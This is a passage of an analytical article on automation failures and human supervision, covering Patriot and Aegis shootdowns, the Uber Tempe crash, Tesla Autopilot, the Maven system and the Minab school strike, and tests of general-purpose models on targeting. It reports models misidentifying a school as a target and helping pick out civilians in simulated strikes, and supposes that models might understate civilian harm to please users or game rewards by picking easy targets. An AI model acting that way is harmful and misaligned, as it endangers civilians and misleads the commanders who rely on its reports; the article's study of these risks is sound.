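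The equipment contributed more to a more recent case. On 22 December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg, which also has Aegis, shot down an F/A-18 that was about to land on the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Both crew members ejected and survived. A second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind another F/A-18. The Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, had been firing drones and cruise missiles at the ships, and the Gettysburg's crew mistook the first jet for a Houthi cruise missile.

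TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the Navy's investigation, which found that the cruiser's friend-or-foe system had failed intermittently, as had Link 16, the data link that ships and aircraft use to share their positions. The sailors on watch did not know that the identification system was down, so they could still take a missing friendly reply as evidence that an aircraft was hostile. A Navy officer said the software fault behind the identification problem was not confined to cruisers.

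The investigation still found that the captain was wrong to fire, given all the information available to him. His ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group and had taken no part in planning that day's air strike. In a public statement quoted by Janes, the Navy listed only human causes: too little training together, sailors who did not speak up forcefully enough, and poor cohesion across the group. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the officer directing the watch gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report that the ship was firing.

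The loss of three US F-15E fighters to friendly fire over Kuwait in March 2026 is not yet evidence for or against automation, because no official finding appears to be public. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* compared the losses with those of the Tornado and the Gettysburg's F/A-18. But the Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the early findings, reported that a Kuwaiti pilot had fired. If so, an automated air-defence battery did not shoot the jets down, though bad data could still have misled the pilot.

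### Are such accidents inevitable?

Hawley calls the 2003 shootdowns "normal accidents", a term from the sociologist Charles Perrow. Perrow's theory covers systems that are complex, so their parts can interact in ways nobody expects, and tightly coupled, so one event leads to the next before anyone can intervene. Tightly coupled systems need central control, because small mishaps spread quickly, but complex systems need decisions by people on the spot who understand the problem. No organisation can fully meet both needs, so on this view some accidents are bound to happen. The loss of the F/A-18 fits the theory well, because radar interference, a new safeguard and a misunderstood order combined to cause it.

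Ding argues that both this view and the rival view, that well-run organisations can operate dangerous systems safely, pay too little attention to what happens before a weapon enters service. The Pentagon has usually bought software under the waterfall model, in which a contractor receives a list of requirements, then designs, builds and tests the system in that order. The people who will operate it have a say only near the end, when it is too late or too expensive to change a confusing display. Contractors may also never learn how crews actually use the equipment. Jaffe recalled that the Navy discussed the written requirements for Aegis in a single meeting of a few hours.

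Dhahran is strong evidence for Ding's view. The engineers understood the fault and had written a correction, but they did not know that crews were leaving their batteries on for days. The Tornado case also supports him, because prewar tests had shown that a Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, and nobody had corrected the problem. Both failures surprised the crews, but other people had known about the faults. Ding accepts that the interference in the F/A-18 case was harder to foresee.

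Ding's evidence is weaker for the general claim that the waterfall model causes accidents. He studies three accidents and one success, the Air Force software that scheduled flights during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Its developers worked closely with users and fixed an overload within 12 hours, but Ding acknowledges that this was a single mission. The waterfall model was also so common that it must have produced many systems that had no such accident. To show that it makes accidents more likely, he would need to compare accident rates between systems developed in different ways, and there is hardly any public data for that.

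Frequent revision has its own risks. The Army changed the Patriot's software six times during the Gulf conflict, and Skeel attributes the mismatched time conversions to one of the wartime changes. If the programmers had talked with crews earlier, they would have learned that batteries ran for days, but not which lines of code still used the old conversion.

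## Does a human supervisor catch the errors?

In most of the failures described so far, a person in charge could have stopped the machine. The driver at Williston could have braked, and the Patriot crews of 2003 could have held fire. Carmakers and armies rely on such people to catch errors that engineers did not foresee.

How much a supervisor helps depends on three rates. Let e be the share of the machine's decisions that are wrong, m the share of those errors that the supervisor misses, and w the share of correct decisions that the supervisor wrongly overrules. The error rate of the two together is

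e·m + (1 − e)·w

Suppose a machine errs once in 1,000 decisions, and its supervisor misses a tenth of the errors and never overrules a correct decision. Together they err once in 10,000. Engineers then cut the machine's error rate to one in 10,000, but the supervisor, who now hardly ever sees an error, misses 80% of them. The pair now errs once in 12,500, so nearly all of the improvement is lost. If the supervisor also overrules one correct decision in 2,000, the pair errs about once in 1,700, which is more often than the machine would alone.

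### Why people watch reliable machines badly

Staying alert while nothing happens is hard mental work, and Hawley, the Army psychologist who studied the Patriot, thinks it is unrealistic to expect people to do this for long. After the 2003 shootdowns, Major General Michael Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss, home of the Army's air-defence school, described the crews' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic" and asked how to make them vigilant at the right moment.

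Human supervisors are worse at catching a machine's errors when it usually works well. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides the resulting mistakes into errors of omission, where a person does nothing because the machine raised no alarm, and errors of commission, where a person follows the machine's wrong advice. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made more of these errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

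Supervisors can stop paying attention even when they know the danger. CSET's study quotes an email from Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, who tried Autopilot shortly before the Williston crash. He wrote that he got so comfortable he drove past his exits while busy with emails and calls, which he admitted was "not a recommended use".

People also lose skills that they rarely use. Airline pilots now leave much routine flying to automation. On 1 June 2009, the crew of Air France Flight 447 had to take over suddenly above the Atlantic when ice made the speed readings inconsistent and the autopilot shut off. The crew's responses stalled the aircraft, and it crashed. They had little experience of stalls, because automation normally prevents them, and a flurry of alerts made the situation hard to understand. A supervisor who takes over in an emergency must first work out the speed, the traffic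 and what has just changed, which someone already flying or driving by hand would know.

### Do people follow bad advice?

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how readily people defer to a machine in a military task. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether the adviser was well tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was right.

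The researchers expected people with a little knowledge of AI to trust it most, and their model supported this. The chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, rose to 25% for those with more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. But switching is not necessarily an error, since the advice could be right. Participants also averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, when guessing would have given 2.5, and a person who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. The experiment is therefore better evidence of willingness to rely on AI than of whether a skilled operator would abandon a sound judgement.

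A follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), gave the same task to people closer to the job: 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. It compared them with 702 people from the first experiment who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The main comparison used only the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a picture guide. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer in an estimated 8.3% of cases, compared with 18.2% for the comparison group. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often, as sensible users should, when the AI was well tested as when it was still in testing.

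The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and concludes that unwarranted distrust of AI was more common than automation bias. The 45% figure is probably too high, because the study seems to have included rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer, and keeping a correct answer after the AI confirms it isn't rejecting advice. Each participant in the public sample had five easy rounds, and about four in nine rounds came with AI advice, which makes about 1,560 trials in total, close to the 1,592 that the study counts.

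The result on wrong advice does not depend on this problem, and it is encouraging for armies. Military training may not explain it, though. The researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI tools had become much more common. The cadets were also better at the task from the start, getting 77% of practice answers right against the public's 52%, although the estimates adjust for this. More importantly, the survey took a median of 12 minutes and prompted participants to reconsider after each piece of advice, so it could not measure errors of omission, which are the main danger for someone on a long, uneventful watch.

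### The Uber crash in Tempe

The crash that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 involved this kind of error of omission. Uber was testing its automated driving system in a Volvo. A trained operator sat at the wheel, with instructions to watch the road, keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency. At 9:58 pm, the pedestrian, a 49-year-old woman, was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crossing, as the car approached at about 45 mph.

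The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never labelled her a pedestrian. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the sequence from the car's data:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
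| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Every time the label changed, the software discarded the object's previous positions and treated it as new, so it could not detect that one object was moving steadily across the road. The engineers had also not planned for people crossing outside a crosswalk, though Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times and the company's operators had reported encountering such people.

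The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but did not brake. Uber's engineers had programmed a one-second pause whenever avoiding a collision required very hard braking, because they worried that false detections would make the car brake violently for nothing. During the pause, the system could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but nothing alerted the operator that it had begun. When it ended, the car could no longer avoid the collision within Uber's braking limits. In such cases, the system was designed to sound an alert and slow the car gradually, without braking fully to soften the impact. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

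The operator had been streaming a video on her phone throughout the trip. She had looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. About six seconds before impact she looked down again, and she looked up with one second left. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car struck the pedestrian.

An attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe. The NTSB calculated that such an operator would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and start to respond. Earlier in the trip, the actual operator had taken control three seconds after the system warned her that it was disengaging. In the emergency, the warning gave her only 0.2 seconds.

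The NTSB named the Uber operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It also faulted Uber for overseeing its operators poorly and doing too little about their complacency. She had completed the route 73 times with the system driving. A camera in the car recorded her face, but Uber made too little use of such tools to supervise its operators.

Uber had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking during tests, partly because Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements with its automatic braking switched on. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result, but a track test by Thatcham Research, a British car-safety laboratory, also found that a standard Volvo would stop in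 time or slow down considerably. For this hazard, a simple automatic backup would have been more useful than a bored human supervisor. Uber later kept Volvo's systems on, removed the pause and changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when the object's label changed.

### Making drivers pay attention

Uber could choose, train and film its operators, but carmakers sell driver assistance to anyone with a licence. They therefore rely on monitoring built into the car, such as steering-wheel sensors and a camera facing the driver.

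In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. The recall resulted from an NHTSA inquiry that reviewed 956 crashes. The agency found a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do (Washington Times, 2024). It also found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role.

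Tesla's remedy was a software update that made alerts more prominent, added checks when a driver switched on the automatic steering, and suspended drivers from using it if they repeatedly failed to pay attention. According to CSET's study, the update came with no training, only a written summary that drivers could ignore.

In April 2024, NHTSA closed its inquiry and immediately opened another into whether the recall had worked. It had identified 20 crashes of cars that already had the update. In five of them, by its preliminary count, the driver had inadvertently cancelled the automatic steering while the cruise control stayed on, so the car kept its speed with nobody deliberately steering. The crash count doesn't show whether the update reduced the crash rate, because the rate also depends on how far the updated cars had driven. More direct evidence comes from a test at the agency's laboratory,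 where, with the camera covered, staff could find no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. The agency also objected that part of the remedy worked only if owners opted in, and that drivers could easily reverse it, according to Axios' *U.S. safety regulators investigate Tesla's autopilot recall* (2024).

Even a system that perfectly monitored a driver's eyes and hands could show only that the driver was facing the road and holding the wheel, not that the driver understood what was ahead.

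Attention also can't make up for a late warning. On 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7, an electric car, was travelling at 116 km/h (72 mph) with driver assistance on when it reached roadworks on an expressway in Anhui province, China. According to Xiaomi's published timeline, the car warned of an obstacle, and the driver took control about a second later. The car hit a concrete barrier at about 97 km/h, between two and four seconds after the warning. Three people died. At 116 km/h, a driver who takes one second to react and then brakes as hard as possible needs about 90 metres to stop, and a car covers only about 64 metres in two seconds. If the shorter interval is right, the driver could have stopped in time only by noticing the roadworks before the warning.

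### Help from a distance

Waymo says that the remote staff for its driverless cars do not drive or continuously watch them, but answer questions when the software has low confidence. This avoids the boredom of a long watch, but it depends on the software detecting when it needs help. That is difficult because learned systems often have high confidence in wrong answers, and a car that misreads a scene this way will not request help. Help can also come too late, as it did in the Cruise crash.

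Human supervisors can also introduce errors. In January 2026, a remote assistant wrongly cleared a Waymo car to pass a stopped school bus, contributing to a violation that the human check should have prevented. Remote assistants see the street through the car's cameras and join a scene already under way, so they have much less information than a driver who has just watched the bus pull up. They may also feel pressure to get the car out of other people's way.

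Cummings calls all self-driving "human-assisted driving", which blurs the difference between a person who steers the car and one who answers an occasional question. The second arrangement is much closer to automation, and for most of the journey it has no human supervisor to catch an error.

### Patriot crews and Aegis crews

A Patriot battery always has a crew at its screens when it is operating, but Hawley doubts that this amounts to control. US policy has long required "positive human control" of such weapons without clearly defining it, and in his experience the Army could meet the requirement with little more than "a warm body" at the console. He argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in fact fully automatic, whatever its official mode.

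The Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which a person must authorise each launch, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless someone stops it. According to CSET's study, in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed the wrong target. The operator formally made the decision but in practice passed on the software's decision.

Hawley blames the Army more than the crews. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army trusted the Patriot more, yet it used less experienced crews and trained them less. The training consisted largely of drills with set responses, which left operators as prone as the software to fail in unfamiliar situations. An Army board later recommended a reprimand for the officer whose order led to the loss of the F/A-18, because he had not called off the engagement after launch. Hawley thinks the board was judging in hindsight, since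 the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

His account relies mainly on his own experience, and he had a stake in being proved right. But he described the risks in a 1992 paper, 11 years before the shootdowns, and he says one of the Army's investigators told him the paper had predicted everything that happened. The Army has since taught crews to question the system's classifications and added checks before firing. But as of 2017, it had not made training much longer, and it still moved operators to other jobs before they became really proficient.

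The Navy's Aegis has much the same modes as the Patriot and can also fire without human input, but Kahn and colleagues at CSET found that the Army and Navy use the two systems very differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the Patriot's default. The Navy has several qualified sailors work on identifying a radar track, even when Aegis could identify it alone, and a 1991 training manual warned them that the friend-or-foe equipment might be faulty.

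Doctrine and training clearly change how crews treat similar machines, but it is less clear that the Navy's approach causes fewer wrongful shootdowns. The Vincennes and the Gettysburg both had Aegis, and the Vincennes crew overrode accurate data. The Navy's manual also told sailors to assume that a contact was hostile if time was short and no friendly reply came. The two services face different threats, and a Patriot crew facing a ballistic missile may have less time to deliberate than a ship's crew facing an approaching aircraft. The comparison is better evidence of the kind of mistake to expect, since crews who defer to the machine will repeat its errors, while crews who trust their own judgement will sometimes reject its correct data.

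### When supervision is real

A supervisor first needs enough time to correct an error, and engineers can calculate how much. The time between when a person could first recognise the error and when it is too late to correct it must be longer than the person needs to notice, understand and act. The crew that fired on the Tornado had about a minute, which was enough for further checks. The Uber operator had 1.2 seconds after the software recognised the emergency, so she could guard against that error only if she was already watching the road.

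The supervisor also needs information that does not come from the failed part of the machine. A driver can look through the windscreen, but a Patriot operator who sees only a symbol labelled "missile" has nothing to check it against. A second operator looking at the same symbol adds little. Data from another radar or a radio call to the aircraft would help more.

Training has to include cases where the machine is wrong, because otherwise crews will learn that agreeing with it is always correct. Hawley wants operators to build trust gradually, by learning from experience when they can rely on the system, and to practise on hard cases that go beyond the drills.

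Finally, supervisors must be able to refuse. Hawley's main complaint about the Patriot's automatic mode is that it gives operators few ways to influence a decision short of switching it off or stopping a launch. Their superiors must also accept refusals, or people may not press their doubts, as happened on the Gettysburg. If an army tells crews in its procedures to trust a system more than its accuracy justifies, the fault lies with the organisation, not the operator's psychology, as Kahn and colleagues note in the cadet study.

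Close supervision is not always desirable. Hawley accepts that having to approve each shot may overwhelm a crew facing a large salvo of ballistic missiles, and that too little trust in the system could then be as dangerous as too much. In that case, people can exercise control beforehand by deciding when and where to switch on the automatic mode, but they should not claim to be checking each decision.

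Armies could measure the difference between real and nominal supervision. During exercises, they could insert false missile tracks among genuine ones without warning the crew, then count how many false tracks the crew approves and how many genuine ones it rejects. These counts would estimate m and w. Hawley reports that in tests of new Patriot software, incidents like those of 2003 still occurred, particularly when events departed from the script.

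## What is known about learned AI failing in military use?

The Patriot and Aegis failures involved mainly rule-based software, and official investigators examined most of them. Failures of learned military systems are much less well documented. No army publishes reports comparable to NHTSA's crash reports, and no official body appears to have published a finding that a learned system caused or contributed to a particular accident or wrongful strike. The evidence comes from public statements by officers and manufacturers, journalists' unnamed sources, and a few often-repeated stories.

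| Case | Best public evidence of the software's part |
|---|---|
| US Air Force target recogniser, 2021 | Named witness, a general |
| Marines and a detection robot | Anecdote |
| Accuracy of the Pentagon's Maven system | Press report of Pentagon data, 2024 |
| US Navy drone boats, 2025 | Press report, unnamed source |
| AI-guided drones in Ukraine | Named witness, a manufacturer |
| US Air Force planning exercise, 2025 | Named witness, a general |
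| School in Minab, Iran, 2026 | Press report on an unpublished official inquiry |
| Chinese ship in the Middle East, 2026 | Press report, four unnamed sources |

Testimony from a named witness is stronger evidence than an anonymous account because other people can question the witness. But even the generals gave their figures without the supporting test reports.

### Recognising targets

The most quoted case is an experimental targeting program that Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described in 2021 (Defense One, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*). The program performed well when its sensor viewed one surface-to-surface missile at a slant. The Air Force then gave it data from another sensor, used to look for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time"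 on this data, while its confidence was 90%.

This failure combines distribution shift with very poor calibration. If a crew had trusted every detection with a confidence above 80%, they would probably have accepted most of the program's answers, and about three-quarters of those would have been wrong.

Simpson's account does not show which change reduced performance the most, because the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once. He was also speaking from memory about an experimental program, which may never have been close to use in a real weapon. He blamed the training data rather than the algorithm, and he did not think the Air Force should give up on such software.

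Better training data may be hard to get for military systems. An air force can't easily photograph Russian or Chinese missiles from every angle, whereas a carmaker can send out more cars to photograph pedestrians. Developers increasingly use artificial images in place of the missing photographs, but these help only as far as they resemble what the sensor will record in use.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about military AI, describes a test of a robot in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Engineers working for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent several days training the robot to detect Marines as they walked around. Eight Marines then tried to reach it undetected, and all succeeded. Some somersaulted towards it, two hid under a cardboard box, and one disguised himself as a fir tree. A human guard would have spotted them at once, but the robot had been trained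 on people walking. This is only an anecdote, which Scharre heard from a DARPA official. It illustrates narrow training well but gives little indication of how a detector with broader training would perform.

The accuracy figures for Maven come closer to real operations. The Maven Smart System, made by the US company Palantir, combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence to mark and rank possible targets. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026), Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. These figures are Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, so they do not show how accurate Maven is today.

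These accuracy figures are hard to interpret, even as a record of past performance, because they do not separate missed detections from false ones and they leave out speed. For example, an analyst who judges 100 images at 84% accuracy gets 84 right and 16 wrong. A machine that judges 1,000 images in the same time at 60% accuracy gets 600 right and 400 wrong. An army that wants to find more targets may reasonably prefer the machine if someone has time to catch the 400 mistakes.

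### Drones at sea and in Ukraine

Many failures of uncrewed vehicles that are easy to blame on AI have other causes. During a US Navy test off California in July 2025, one drone boat stalled and another ran into its side and over its deck, Reuters reported the following month. In a separate test some weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. A person with direct knowledge of the accidents told Reuters that software failures and human error both contributed, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and external autonomy software.

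The tests Reuters described are fair evidence that the Navy had trouble combining software from different suppliers, but poor evidence about learned systems. The account doesn't show that a neural network misread a scene, and two programs that fail to exchange commands properly can cause an accident even if both are entirely rule-based.

In Ukraine, a pilot who flies an attack drone by radio may lose it when the enemy jams the link, which is not an AI failure. With many newer drones, the pilot picks a target on the screen and AI software steers the drone over the last stretch without needing the link. In a 2025 study for the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar reported that this kind of autonomy raised the share of drones that hit their targets from between 10% and 20% to around 70% or 80%. These figures are estimates, not results from a published trial. If they are roughly right,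 learned software has made these weapons much more effective, mainly because it keeps working when the radio link fails.

Software does worse when it has to find the target itself. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. He thinks it works for large offensives against targets in the open. His admission is more believable because he has an interest in selling drones, but he did not say how often the software picks something that is not a target. Aero Center and every other Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times leave the final command to an operator.

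### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles struck a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Pentagon started a full inquiry in March but has not published its report. In October, its officials planned to withhold the report until at least after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. No inquiry has therefore publicly established what part, if any, AI-supported targeting played in the strike.

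*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports the inquiry's findings as described by unnamed officials involved in it. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided the two by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. One analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The site went into Maven under its old classification as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and came out as a recommended target for the first day.

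The officials said that some staff at US Central Command, which carried out the strike, relied too heavily on Maven's AI. These staff expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is not clear why. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

Over-reliance on AI was only one of the causes the officials gave. The White House had demanded an overwhelming first attack, which left less time to finalise targets. The Pentagon had cut Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from such a team reviewed the site. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that a formal check of the intelligence behind a target is optional, and that it remains unclear whether Central Command carried one out. According to Military Times, former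 military officials said that humans, not AI, were to blame. In a finding about the military's conduct rather than its software, United Nations investigators concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target.

Nobody has shown that a learned image-recognition program labelled the school at Minab a base. If the officials are right, people made an error of omission by leaving a check to the machine. The same stale record could have led to the same strike without Maven, but Maven helped compress hours of staff work into several minutes, which may have removed some chances to notice the mistake.

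Palantir has since added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the function had already caught some anomalies. Its value depends on how often it misses them, and no figure for that is public.

### What general-purpose models can do, and how often

Maven also contains Claude, a general-purpose model made by the US company Anthropic. Military Times reports that Claude ranks targets by importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike. *Testing the Limits* (2026), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, argues that the military has adopted such models much faster than anyone can test them for this work.

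Cummings argues in her 2025 position paper for NeurIPS that no generative model should control or guide a weapon, even indirectly. Generative models, which produce text, images or other content, sometimes make things up, or "hallucinate". She reports that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, invented material in 28.6% of cases in a study of scientific writing and 58% in a study of legal questions. Without substantial human help, it produced successful plans in about 12% of attempts. In a route-planning test, it succeeded 10.3% of the time, and 14.7% when researchers tried to help it picture the grid. She adds that such models struggle with mathematics, and that researchers disagree about whether the models can check their own work.

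Cummings then considers what a weapon would need from such a model. In the 1991 Gulf War, American forces bombed an Iraqi plant with an English sign identifying it as a baby milk factory. The US said the sign was a ruse and the plant made biological weapons, and people still dispute which it was. To decide, a commander would have to consider what the plant had made before, whether it could have been converted, and why the sign was in English. Cummings thinks a model that invents facts can only add to this uncertainty. She also doubts that supervisors would help, because large amounts of false information would overload them until they accepted the system's output.

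The evidence that GPT-4 can't do these things is now of little use for judging newer models. In July 2025, some months before the conference, a Google DeepMind model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. A model that can run ordinary software can also use it for calculations. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) reports that models could do some military and intelligence tasks that previously needed scarce, highly trained experts. The tests covered locating people from fragments of information and engineering drones to strike a moving target. Anthropic published the results as a warning about misuse.

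But a model that can do a task may not do it reliably. The research organisation METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each takes a skilled person. It then estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time. This was a few minutes for GPT-4 and at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, which is the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. At an 80% success rate, the figure for Mythos Preview falls to about three hours.

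METR fits an S-shaped curve to its results. With a half-way point of 16 hours, the chance of completing a task that takes a person t hours is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/16)^k)

Setting p(3) to 80% gives k ≈ 0.83. Extending the curve to higher success rates gives these rough lengths:

| Required success rate | Length of task for a skilled person |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours |
| 90% | about 1 hour |
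| 99% | about 4 minutes |
| 99.9% | about 14 seconds |

The last three rows are extrapolations. A few badly written tasks could make a model look unreliable on short jobs it handles well. Software tasks also differ from targeting tasks, partly because an engineer can rerun a failed program but no one can undo a missile launch. Still, the calculation shows how a model can succeed half the time on work that takes a skilled person two days, yet fall far short of 99.9% reliability on jobs that take a few minutes.

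A test closer to targeting also found frequent errors. For *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), the evaluation company Vals AI asked AI models to find people and targets in drone and satellite images. One experiment used satellite photographs of the Minab site from 2024 and 2025, in which a wall separated the school from the base. When told that the images were real, Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a military target in 69% of trials, more often than any other model, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*. NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests* reports that OpenAI's models were among the best but also made mistakes.

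The 69% depends partly on the test's design. Vals counted a trial as an error if the model's box covered the school or its marked point fell inside the building's outline. The base is less than 100 yards away, so a badly drawn box around the base might also have covered the school. The researchers asked for military targets, sometimes exactly three, which may have encouraged the models to mark doubtful buildings. The models might have done much better if asked whether any building looked like a school. Anthropic says the test measured image recognition, not how the model performs in real operations. The result does not show that Claude contributed to the actual strike, but it does weaken the hope that up-to-date photographs alone would have prevented the mistake.

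In another Vals experiment, which used artificial drone images, Claude Opus 5.5 helped to pick out four adults, who were civilians or surrendering soldiers, and two small children. The model produced a message refusing to continue only after simulated strikes on them. Self-checking cannot protect people if it happens after the strike, even if it reaches the correct conclusion.

These results support Cummings's view that general-purpose models are too unreliable to choose targets alone. Anthropic, which has fallen out with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, says much the same about fully autonomous weapons. The results give weaker support to her wider proposal to ban generative models from weapon control and targeting until researchers can predict hallucinations, because nobody can predict exactly when a tired analyst will make a mistake either. For a model that only assists people,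 it is more useful to compare the errors analysts make with and without it. No such comparison for real targeting work appears to be public.

### How a wrong answer reaches a strike

Software that collects intelligence, suggests targets or proposes plans is called a decision-support system. It doesn't fire anything, so the US directive on autonomous weapons does not cover it, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems*. They describe how such a system might be used in a strike. It combines intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of civilian harm. An analyst picks one and asks for ways to attack it. When the target prepares to move, the system proposes using an aircraft that is already nearby but carries a bomb with a larger blast. An officer, a commander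 and a military lawyer then weigh the risk of letting the target escape against the greater danger to civilians.

Suppose the system labels an apartment building as a barracks. The estimate of civilian harm will be too low because the residents will be counted as soldiers. The plan will include a bomb suited to a barracks, and the lawyer will use the low estimate to judge whether the attack is proportionate. Everything on the screen will be consistent because it all follows from the same mistake, so each person may do their job properly and still approve an attack on a home.

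This is why several human checks can catch few more errors than one. If three reviewers each independently miss one error in ten, one error in 1,000 gets past all three. If they all rely on the same false label and would miss the same errors, one in ten gets through. As with a Patriot crew, the remedy is evidence from outside the system, perhaps a recent photograph or a street map.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways also list errors specific to AI. A model trained to please its users may understate civilian harm when an accurate estimate would complicate the mission. A model rewarded for targets that analysts confirm may learn to select easy ones over important ones. Researchers have seen such faults in experiments, but Rosen and Anderson-Samways present them as plausible risks in military systems, not documented failures there.

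In 2026, a wrong answer seems to have passed partway along such a chain. CNN reported in September that American forces had prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report, whose author had used AI to prepare it, wrongly identified the ship's cargo as components for nuclear weapons. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN relied on four unnamed sources, and attributes the mistaken identification to an analyst. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) blames the AI more directly. Either way, once the claim was in an intelligence report, the people planning the operation had reason to treat it as a colleague's finding. The military called off the operation before anyone boarded the ship, so some later check worked.

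When AI produces plans quickly, people have trouble checking them all. In a US Air Force exercise in 2025, staff had to plan how to strike a set of targets with the aircraft and weapons available. Major General Robert Claude said they wrote three plans in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Not all of the AI's plans would have worked, according to ThreatBeat's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*. If a person needs two minutes to check a plan, checking ten takes 20 minutes, longer than the staff spent writing their three. The Air Force could check only the most promising plans, or have other software reject the impossible ones first, but having people examine every plan would give up some of the 400-fold gain in speed per plan.

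Luke Cropsey, an Air Force general responsible for its battle-network programmes, favours giving AI narrow jobs. He says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that operators can then still have "a fairly good intuition" of what the results should look like and can second-guess the software. A planner can often see that a proposed route needs more fuel than the aircraft carries, but errors in a ranked list of 1,000 targets drawn from more than 150 data streams are much harder to spot.

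## What changes when an opponent is trying to cause the failure?

In 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy jet, apparently because of accidental radar interference. An enemy able to reproduce that interference could have chosen which battery to disrupt and on which night. Engineers use the term adversarial manipulation for deliberate changes to a system's inputs, signals or training data that make it err. *AI and International Security*, Puscas's report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, treats such attacks separately from safety failures, which are unintended. Attacks also need a separate measure of error, because a system that rarely fails by accident may still fail every time an attacker tries to make it fail.

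### Average error and worst-case error

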